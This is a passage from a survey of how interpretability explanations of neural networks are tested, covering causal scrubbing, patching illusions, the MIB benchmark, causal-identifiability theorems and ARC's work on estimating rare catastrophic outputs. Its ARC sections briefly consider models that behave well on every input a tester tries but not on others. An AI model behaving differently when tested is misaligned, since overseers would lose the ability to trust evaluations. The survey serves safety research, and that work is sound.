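The first results were mixed. One test covered induction, in which a model that has already read "Mrs Patel" predicts "Patel" when "Mrs" appears again. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of a small model's performance. The figure rose to 86% after Redwood Research let the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and made other changes. In a network that checked whether brackets balanced, explanations recovered 72% to 88% of performance, and the most detailed one recovered the least.

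It is hard to decide whether 86% is a success. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, has since said that the work's main contribution was negative results, which led the group to give up interpretability research a few months later. He now thinks researchers should judge methods that use a network's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commentator replied that explanations of some toy networks, such as those trained on modular arithmetic, had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

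A false explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. Suppose a network adds up bills but always makes the total £2 too high. The last entry on each bill is a £1 charge or a £1 discount, equally often. A researcher wrongly claims that the network ignores the last entry, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random. Half of the replacements change nothing and leave the error at £2. A quarter turn a charge into a discount, which removes the error, and a quarter turn a discount into a charge, which raises the error to £4. The average error is still £2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score.

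This failure by cancellation is fairly easy to fix by comparing the outputs one bill at a time, which would show that half of the totals had changed. Redwood Research also suggests letting an adversary add to the explanation whatever detail would most affect its score. Neither method helps when two features always occur together in the data. If colour and size had agreed in every photograph of the berries, causal scrubbing could not have told a colour detector from a size detector.

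### States the network never produces

An interchange intervention inserts a state that the network has on some input, which is an advantage over inserting zeros or random noise. Under the rule in *Causal Abstraction*, a patched value has a meaning only if some input produces it. But combining parts of two such states can create a state that no input produces. Suppose the adding network stores x next to x + y, and the researcher patches only x + y from (9, 9, 1) into (1, 2, 3). The network then has x = 1 and x + y = 18, which would require y to be 17, although it has only ever received digits. It might do anything in this state, so its output would be little evidence of how it normally adds.

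The best reply is that some mismatches are harmless and researchers can often avoid the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as setting aside part of the state for activity that has no effect on behaviour. A mismatch confined to that part should not matter. To avoid other mismatches, researchers can choose pairs whose mixture some input could have produced. A source with x + y = 8 would work in this example, since the base's x is 1 and y could be 7. If a hypothesis fails only on mixtures that no input could produce, the failure is weak evidence against it.

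### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, others may compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

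Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, by replacing each head's output with its output on another input. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had the greatest direct effect. Self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for an ablated component, occurred in many later layers of different models, but it was noisy and incomplete, and it varied from head to head. The damage from an ablation can therefore greatly understate what a component normally contributes.

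Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reply that nothing gets repaired. Suppose a head adds 10 points to the score of the right answer and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds. Their combined contribution is 6. When a researcher removes the head, the later component has nothing left to subtract from, so the score falls by 6 points instead of 10. It looks as if the network has recovered 4 points, but the later component has only followed its usual rule. Ahmad and colleagues describe the response of a component r as

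E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where λ is the size of the dose, own_r is a constant, and the slope γ_r is the same with or without an ablation. The sign of the slope determines whether the component counteracts the removed signal or reinforces it. In four language models working on a factual task, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined followed this law.

If the law holds more widely, self-repair is a much bigger problem for inferring a component's importance from a single ablation than for the view itself. How later components respond is also an effect of an internal change, so a good explanation ought to predict it. The other 13 directions still lack such an explanation.

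### The subspace patching illusion

DAS swaps a chosen set of directions, a subspace, within a network's state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can have exactly the expected effect through a pathway the network does not normally use.

A network's state might have two coordinates, c and d. Coordinate c is 1 when some feature is present in the input and −1 when it is absent, but no later component uses it. Coordinate d is 0 on all ordinary inputs, though a positive value would change the answer. The feature normally affects the answer by another route. A researcher patches along the diagonal, the direction in which c and d increase equally, from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0). The two states differ by (1, 1) along the diagonal, so the patched state is (0, 1). Because d is positive, the answer changes just as it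 would if the feature were present. The researcher concludes that the diagonal carries the feature, even though on ordinary inputs c has no effect and d is always 0.

DAS is vulnerable to this because it searches for whatever directions produce the right outputs. Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers need further evidence before calling a subspace faithful, not that they should give up patching subspaces. In the example, patching c and d separately would be enough. Patching c alone has no effect because no later component uses it, and patching d alone has none because d is 0 in both runs. The network also never produces the state (0, 1), so a check for unnatural states would catch it.

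### The microprocessor

The objections so far are about swaps and ablations that give misleading results. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a different objection, using interventions whose effects were clear. They simulated the 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran three video games. Then they removed each transistor in turn to see which games would still start. Some removals made no difference and some stopped every game, but others stopped only one.

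The chip has no *Donkey Kong* module, though a researcher could easily mistake the transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed for one. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and different games happen to rely on them in different ways. The table of removals was correct, but it revealed very little about how the chip works.

A defender of the view can reply that the table contains only the results of changes that Jonas and Kording had already made. It helps little in predicting what would happen to a fourth game, or what would happen if someone altered a signal instead of removing a transistor. Someone who knows that a group of transistors adds binary digits can predict how replacing the carried digit with one from another addition will change the sum, whatever game is running. I think this reply works, but it makes the view more demanding, because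 an explanation then has to predict the effects of changes that nobody has yet made, however many known effects it covers.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods by how well their findings predict the effects of interventions on held-out examples. Its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

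One half of the benchmark is about circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that are supposed to perform a task. To test a circuit, the benchmark patches everything outside it with states from an input that favours a different answer. If m is the model's preference for the right answer over that alternative, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

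where "nothing" means that the patch covers every component. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes and reports two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so the best score is 0.

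*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the benchmark, which had no clear winner for circuits. A method that discards connections with inconsistent effects had some of the best CMD scores, 0.04 or lower on most of the tasks it was entered in. But it scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where a simpler method scored 0.09. A combination of four methods did best on CPR. It scored 2.43 for GPT-2 on the sentences about names, so its circuits preferred the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the model itself. Such a circuit may be useful for improving the model, but it is a poor description of what the model does, so CMD is the better measure of understanding.

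The other half of the benchmark uses IIA to test how well methods locate a given variable. The table shows the average IIA over layers for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

| Method | A city's continent | Order of the answer choices | Carrying the one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 | – | 53 |
| DAS with a small added network | 83 | 81 | – |
| DAS | 75 | 77 | 54 |
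| Selected neurons | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| The whole state | 53 | 46 | 35 |

DAS scored highest in the original comparison, as expected, since it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring. The result for SAEs is more informative. The benchmark chose neurons and SAE features in the same way, and the features did no better, although researchers hope they are closer to the network's real variables. Every method had trouble with carrying the one, and even DAS reached only 65% at its best layer. This low IIA could mean either that Llama does not add the way schoolchildren do or that the methods failed to find where it does.

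High scores are also ambiguous, because a more flexible method can more easily construct a variable instead of finding one. The two non-linear versions of DAS clearly beat the original on facts about cities, but Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can potentially locate any variable, including ones the model does not contain. They ask for further checks that the model uses what these methods find.

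## The view that evidence must rule out rival explanations

An explanation can predict the result of every intervention researchers have tried and still have rivals that predict those results equally well. On a stricter view, a claim about a network's mechanism is justified only if the evidence excludes the other explanations that would have led to the same results. Joshi and colleagues defend this view in *Position*, where they ask researchers to specify three things before making a claim:

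- the quantity claimed, or estimand, which would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly
- the interventions that define this quantity
- the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

For example, a researcher might claim that one location in the network that adds three digits, x, y and z, holds x + y. The researcher intervenes by swapping the state at that location between inputs, and the quantity measured is the resulting change in the output. Until the researcher makes those swaps, the equivalence class of explanations that fit the evidence also contains "the location holds y + z" and "the location has no effect".

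Several explanations may fit the results of even the best experiments. This is harmless if they all give the same answer to the question being asked, because that answer is identifiable even though the full explanation is not. How many rivals researchers need to exclude depends on their purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards politeness may only require knowing which subspace carries the concept, whereas editing a stored fact requires knowing the individual elements. It also depends on their tools. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one may look and weigh the same, but someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

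### What each result about refusal supports

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses some requests. Let h be the model's internal state at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses. At the level of seeing, researchers compare the overall probability of refusal, p(y), with the probability given the state, p(y | h). At the level of doing, they compare p(y) with the probability after they replace the state with h′, p(y | do(h := h′)). The table gives Joshi and colleagues' verdict on a result at each level, including imagining.

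| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The states predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Replacing the states changes the refusal rate | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Replacing the state on one jailbroken prompt leads to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

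Each entry in the last column has a rival explanation that the result does not rule out. If the states predict refusal, an earlier layer may have detected violent words and caused the refusal by another route, leaving only a trace in this layer. If replacing the states changes the refusal rate, this layer is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but a second pathway might produce refusals without it. Testing whether the layer is also necessary requires removing its contribution on prompts that the model normally refuses.

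The wording of published claims often goes further than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers by the rung of the method used and the rung implied by the wording. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could be read as a claim on a higher rung than the method, typically because a paper described a patching result with a word like "encodes" or called its finding "the circuit". The share falls to 47% if such conventional phrases aren't counted, and the seven models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues present this as a measure of how readers might misunderstand the papers, not of how reliable the findings are.

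### The causal hierarchy theorem

The gap between the rungs is mathematical as well as verbal. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns causal models, which specify how each variable depends on others and on chance. For almost every such model, there is another that agrees with it on all questions at one rung but disagrees on some question at the next. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a dartboard, which a dart has no chance of hitting exactly.

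Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and agree in 80% of cases. At least three models fit:

- X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X 80% of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value.
- Y is a fair coin toss, and X copies Y in the same way.
- A hidden variable Z is a fair coin toss, X always copies Z, and Y copies Z 80% of the time.

In all three models, X and Y are both 1 in 40% of cases, both 0 in 40%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 10%. No amount of observation can distinguish the models. But if someone forces X to be 1, Y will be 1 with probability 0.8 in the first model and 0.5 in the other two.

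If X is an internal state and Y is the model's refusal, Y cannot have caused X, because computation runs from earlier layers to later ones. Researchers can therefore discard the second causal model without an experiment. In the third, an earlier layer affects both X and Y, and only an intervention can rule this out.

Similarly, two models can predict the same experimental results but different counterfactuals. Suppose Y is the result of a fair coin toss in one model, whatever X is, while in another the result is reversed when X is 1. Whatever value an experimenter gives X, Y is 1 half the time in both models. But if X was 0 and Y was 1 on some occasion, setting X to 1 instead would have left Y at 1 in the first model and made it 0 in the second. Researchers can test such counterfactuals in a network by rerunning the same input with the same random draw.

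Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, derive a lower limit on the worst-case error of predicting interventions from observation alone. Suppose two explanations fit all the data but disagree about a share d of the possible interventions. A forecaster who has only these data must make the same predictions whichever explanation is true, so under at least one of the explanations the predictions will be wrong for at least d/2 of the interventions. More data of the same kind do not lower this limit if the cases that would distinguish the explanations never occur.

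One illustration uses images of three coloured digits, in which one digit points to one of the others and the label is whether the digit pointed to is at least 5. Large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on held-out images, but they had learned to use colour, and after edits to a single digit their answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. When one digit in ten had a random colour, training included cases where colour and shape conflicted, and the error fell to 3% with enough data.

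### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, p and q, is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p", so one can ask which the network uses and where.

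One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. A search using this strategy found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 assignments of logical operations to neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables using interchange interventions. A search using this strategy tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

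As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because this left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four operations.

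These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a harmless extra connection, and a circuit passes its test by giving the right answers on ordinary inputs, which is easier than predicting the effects of swaps. The 159 mappings passed the harder test. But two mappings that correctly predict every swap agree about those swaps, and a network with spare neurons may contain the variables of both algorithms. The mappings can only conflict about something else, such as which variables matter most or what the network will do on new inputs.

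It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. The paper takes one step in that direction by testing a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each performed those layers' part of the task perfectly. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model, and the paper argues that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

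### Matching any algorithm to any network

In its original form, distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations of a network's internal state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible transformation at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

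1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every input produces a different state at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The adding network shows how a transformation can produce a perfect match by doing the computation itself. Suppose a layer stores x, y and z separately, and a researcher wants to find y + z there. Under the second assumption, the input can be recovered from the layer's state, so the transformation can compute y + z and write the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the transformation has to turn the altered coordinates back into a state the network can process. Under the third assumption, some state leads to whatever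 output the algorithm requires, so the transformation can map the coordinates to that state. The researcher then attributes to the network an addition that the transformation performed.

Sutter and colleagues also found such matches in practice, using a small reversible network as the transformation. When the task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, rotations had located the relevant variables in the early layers but not the last. With the more powerful transformation, this difference disappeared. It also reached an IIA of 100% in language models with random weights, which cannot complete the test sentences, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The theorem does not cover this case, because its fifth assumption requires a network that can do the task.

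The theorem guarantees that a transformation exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new data. One of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the pairs stayed near 50%, probably because their transformation was too small. More importantly, the IIA was low when the test sentences about people used names that had not appeared during fitting. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial to such analyses, since it helps to distinguish insight into a network from memorised patterns.

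Allowing only rotations would avoid the problem, but there is evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways. Rotations followed the language models' progress during training more closely than the powerful transformation did, which might suggest that rotations are closer to how the models work. Sutter and colleagues say they share this intuition but cannot justify it formally.

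In the main reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to older puzzles about what it takes to run a program, such as John Searle's argument that, by a loose enough standard, the wall behind him was running a word processor. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some transformation matches to it, because the match lets someone control the network as the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. People usually want to know what the network will do on inputs outside a fixed list, or after more training.

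Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also manage with arrows in place of faces, provided they can tell up from down. A transformation fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a useful match between an explanation and a system has to use variables native to the system, and that the right restriction may differ between kinds of system and task.

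A related paper, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), uses the fact that a reversible change of variables preserves a causal model exactly if the interventions are translated into the new variables too. Describing a network in new variables can therefore be valid, but a simple intervention in those variables can be a very complicated one in the network, chosen to produce the desired result.

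### When rivals matter

A pragmatist may ask why an explanation that works must also rule out its rivals. Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, argue for judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence of success at the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which can work on the data used to develop them but fail when the data change. Their standard allows several explanations to remain, as long as they agree on the predictions that someone intends to rely on.

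Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this weaker requirement into a procedure. They begin with every candidate explanation that fits the observations, find the intervention that takes the least effort among those on which two candidates disagree, perform it on the network and discard the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly. They repeat this until no permitted intervention below a chosen level of effort makes any two remaining candidates disagree by more than a small tolerance. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, all the remaining candidates are right to within that tolerance about every such intervention, including those that nobody has performed.

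Khanzadeh and colleagues applied their procedure to 18 networks that read coloured digits, using interventions that changed a digit's colour or replaced the digit. At the cost limit they chose, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The true explanation was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and for these, every guarantee held when they checked it against all permitted interventions.

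The guarantee can fail without warning if the true explanation was never a candidate. In three of the networks, the output did not depend on a unit that every candidate treated as essential. Every candidate predicted the same result from changing that unit, so the procedure had no basis for selecting that test. When the permitted interventions included changes to the unit and the cost limit was higher, 97% of the guarantees were false. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Researchers therefore need some tests where the known rivals agree, as well as tests where they disagree. The problem is harder still in real language models, because nobody can list all the candidates and the variables do not each correspond to a single unit.

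### What a robust agent must have learned

The theorems discussed so far limit what people can infer from success. But in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The agent makes a decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to 1 or moving an object two metres to the left. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

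The two-variable example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose a gambler wins £1 for guessing Y correctly. The experimenter sets X to 1 in every round and Y to 0 in a random share q of them. If X causes Y as in the first model, Y is 1 with probability 0.8(1 − q), and the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when q passes 0.375. If a hidden variable causes both, the probability is 0.5(1 − q), and the best guess is 0 for any q above zero. Someone who sees only a perfect gambler's guesses can work out whether X affects Y, and how strongly.

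Richens and Everitt generalise this method. If the agent decides optimally under all mixtures of local interventions, its decisions are enough to identify the causal links and probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, its decisions identify an approximate model, which may omit weak links and whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The proof assumes that the decision does not affect the environment and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It covers all environments except a set of measure zero. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), makes a similar argument for agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals.

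The theorem applies to a person or program that predicts a network if we treat the network as the environment and each prediction as a decision. If the predictions stay close to the best possible under all mixtures of local interventions on the network's inputs and internal states, then one can recover an approximate causal model of the network from those predictions. A predictor this good could not be relying on a correlation that some intervention would break.

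The conclusion has limits. The proof uses a vast range of interventions, so the conclusion does not apply to a predictor that has succeeded only on familiar inputs or a handful of unfamiliar ones. If the interventions change only the inputs, the theorem implies nothing about the internal states. The theorem holds for "almost all" cases, which allows exceptions that form a set of measure zero. Many networks are deterministic, with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and deterministic cases form such a set, so the theorem may not cover them.

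The theorem shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model by querying a successful predictor many times. It does not show that the predictor understands the network well enough to explain it. Geiger and colleagues point out that results of this kind do not restrict the mapping between a model and an agent's internal states, or specify how the agent represents anything. A program could meet the theorem's conditions by running an exact copy of the network, and its owner might know nothing about how the network works.

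### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a researcher who can perform any intervention has to decide which ones would separate the plausible rivals. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to propose five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons, as a hypothesis.
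2. Distinguish information that a network's states contain from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.
4. Find out how components with known roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the original choice of what to study.

They add that every such inference depends on the method of measurement. For instance, the result of activation patching can vary with how researchers alter the input and score the output.

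A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. In the adding network, removing a component that holds x + y would make the total wrong, but so would removing one that only passes on x, so ablation cannot distinguish the two roles. A researcher can distinguish them by running the network on (1, 2, 3) and patching in the component's state from (4, 5, 7). The output becomes 12 if the component holds x + y, but 9 if it holds only x.

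When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect makes the region look relevant to song but is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues compare this to self-repair in language models. They recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities should change, when and how, and which should stay the same.

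The fourth principle matters because components with the same role can be connected in different ways. In mice, a region on each side of the brain is active while the animal prepares a movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Neither experiment alone would have shown that the two sides are partly redundant and that one can restore the other.

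The fifth principle returns to equivalence classes, because the evidence has identified whatever stays the same across all the surviving explanations. Hu and colleagues cite a study of sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of data. Individual features differed between autoencoders, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. In that case, a claim about the subspace has much better support than a claim about any one feature in it.

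## The view that an explanation should estimate behaviour better than sampling

The views discussed so far judge an explanation by whether its predictions are right. An explanation can also be judged by how much computation its predictions take. Anyone can estimate how often a network fails by running it on random inputs, so someone who knows the network's structure ought to do at least as well with the same amount of computation, and much better when failures are rare. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that does theoretical research on AI safety, sets out this view.

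ARC's own example is simple. Suppose a detector labels a model's output as catastrophic if and only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A tester who only counts catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately from about a million runs, or three million in total. A million runs give only a rough estimate for a one-in-a-million condition, but a hundred times as many would still be feasible and would bring each estimate within about 10% of the true value.

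The reduction in runs depends entirely on the claim that the conditions are independent. If the conditions tended to occur together, so that the true probability was 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a hundred million, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

ARC wants to use such estimates in training. One process would search for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes more likely, while another would adjust the model to make them less likely. If training relies on sampling, a failure that never appears in the sample has no effect on how the model is adjusted.

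### Heuristic estimators

The programme grew out of a question about mathematics, where people often estimate quantities they cannot calculate or prove. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is a billion. About one in a billion whole numbers of this size is prime, so a sensible estimate is 1,000. Proving that the answer lies between 500 and 2,000 might take more computation than anyone could perform.

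A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that would formalise this kind of reasoning. It takes a mathematical expression Y and an argument π about it, and returns a best guess at Y's value, G(Y | π). Like a proof checker, it does not look for arguments itself, and its guess is only as good as the arguments it receives. If π contains a proof that Y lies between two numbers, the guess should also lie between them.

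By default, the estimator treats the parts of an expression as independent until it is given an argument that they are related. For example, if a, b and c are each true half the time in the logical circuit "(a and b) and (b and c)", each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the default estimate is 1/16. Given the argument that b appears in both brackets, the estimator should raise its estimate to 1/8, which is correct.

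Christiano and colleagues also illustrate how the estimator should respond to partial calculations. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. At first, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If the estimator is then given the digit for √101, which is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Someone who treated that one digit as a sample of the others would guess 20 × 5 = 100. The true sum is 78.

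One proposal is that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, since otherwise it could correct them. But ARC could not tell from properties like this when an estimate was good enough, whereas comparing the estimate with one from sampling provides a standard.

### The matching sampling principle

In the formal statement, M is an architecture, meaning the layout of a network, and θ is the network's parameters. M_θ is the finished network with any catastrophe detector attached, so its output is a single number. Its input x is a string of random bits, and the aim is to estimate its average output, E_x[M_θ(x)]. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G_M, and for every θ there is an explanation π of length O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

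1. G_M(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

Each architecture has one estimator, so everything specific to a particular network has to come from its parameters and its explanation. The explanation's size is limited to O(|θ|), meaning at most some fixed multiple of the network's size, because ARC hopes to learn the explanation alongside the parameters. Without a limit, the explanation could list the output for every input.

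The time limit is roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, which is 10,000 runs if ε is 0.01. The error limit is the expected squared error from averaging that many independent runs. For N runs this error is Var/N, so substituting N = 1/ε² gives ε²Var, the right-hand side of the second condition.

Sampling therefore satisfies the first condition and, on average, the second, without any explanation. The principle is substantive only because it requires the estimator to be mechanistic, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

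### What "mechanistic" means

Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces a network's average output from its structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, states this as a rule that an estimator must never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the network's components and anything else calculated from them. An estimator may still examine randomly chosen cases, as long as it draws no conclusion about the rest.

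Suppose an explanation suggests a network's average output is 0, but the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. ARC says a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 if n is large, because it has learned about only 100 inputs. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, but the estimator should not answer 1 until it has that explanation.

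Requiring an explanation to estimate behaviour better than sampling seems unreasonable for an ordinary network. The requirement makes more sense for a model that might behave well on every input a tester is likely to try, because a hundred good answers from that model would be poor evidence about its answers to other inputs.

ARC's argument that such an estimator can match sampling begins with a circuit that takes 100 random bits. Treating its parts as independent suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and the difference is too large to be chance. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. ARC considers two possible reasons for it. One is that parts of the circuit share inputs. If the explanation includes this fact, the estimator needs no runs. The other is that the output depends only on the first ten bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations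 happen to give 1. If the explanation includes which bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

If only 512 cases can be checked, the estimator counts the rest as evenly split, and its expected error is only a little lower than a sampler's. ARC therefore claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in every case will do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

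### Asking about a random context

ARC points out a flaw in the first version of the principle. The explanation can contain the network's average output as a single number, which the estimator can copy. Such an explanation would be short and would give a fast, exact estimate without explaining anything.

ARC's repair is to give the network a second input, c, called the context. Someone has to provide the explanation before anyone draws c at random, and the estimator must then find the average output for that context. The second condition becomes

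E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

For a chatbot, c might be the subject of a conversation and x the exact words of the request. If the context is 1,000 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible questions, and no explanation of permitted length can store all the answers.

The limit applies to the average error over contexts because no estimator could be expected to handle every context. A context might encode a computer program for the network to run, and an explanation written beforehand could not describe the structure of every possible program. An estimator can therefore satisfy the principle while being badly wrong about a few contexts. Safety researchers usually ask about a particular situation because it worries them, and it may well be one of those contexts.

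### Building the explanation during training

Even the repaired principle is only a claim that an adequate explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds that the explanation can be found. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, into parameters θ = T(s). An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces an explanation π = E(s) in time O(Time(T)). The error limit is now an average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining a network takes as much computation as training it, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

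Cryptography gives another reason to watch training instead of examining the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless. But someone who had watched the training could have recorded each piece of structure as it appeared, as ARC plans to do.

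The estimator has to rely on this record without checking it. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random settings of the parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can report what happened, but it cannot give a short proof from the weights alone that the average is high. ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee covers the whole procedure and does not require the estimator to verify the explanation.

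### Estimating rare outputs

The first tests of this approach on language models had mixed results. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small models produce outputs too rare to appear in a random sample. One kind of method fitted a distribution to the models' internal numbers and extrapolated it to rare values. Another kind, importance sampling, searched for inputs that lead to the rare output and corrected the estimate for the bias this search introduced. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which is not mechanistic, did best.

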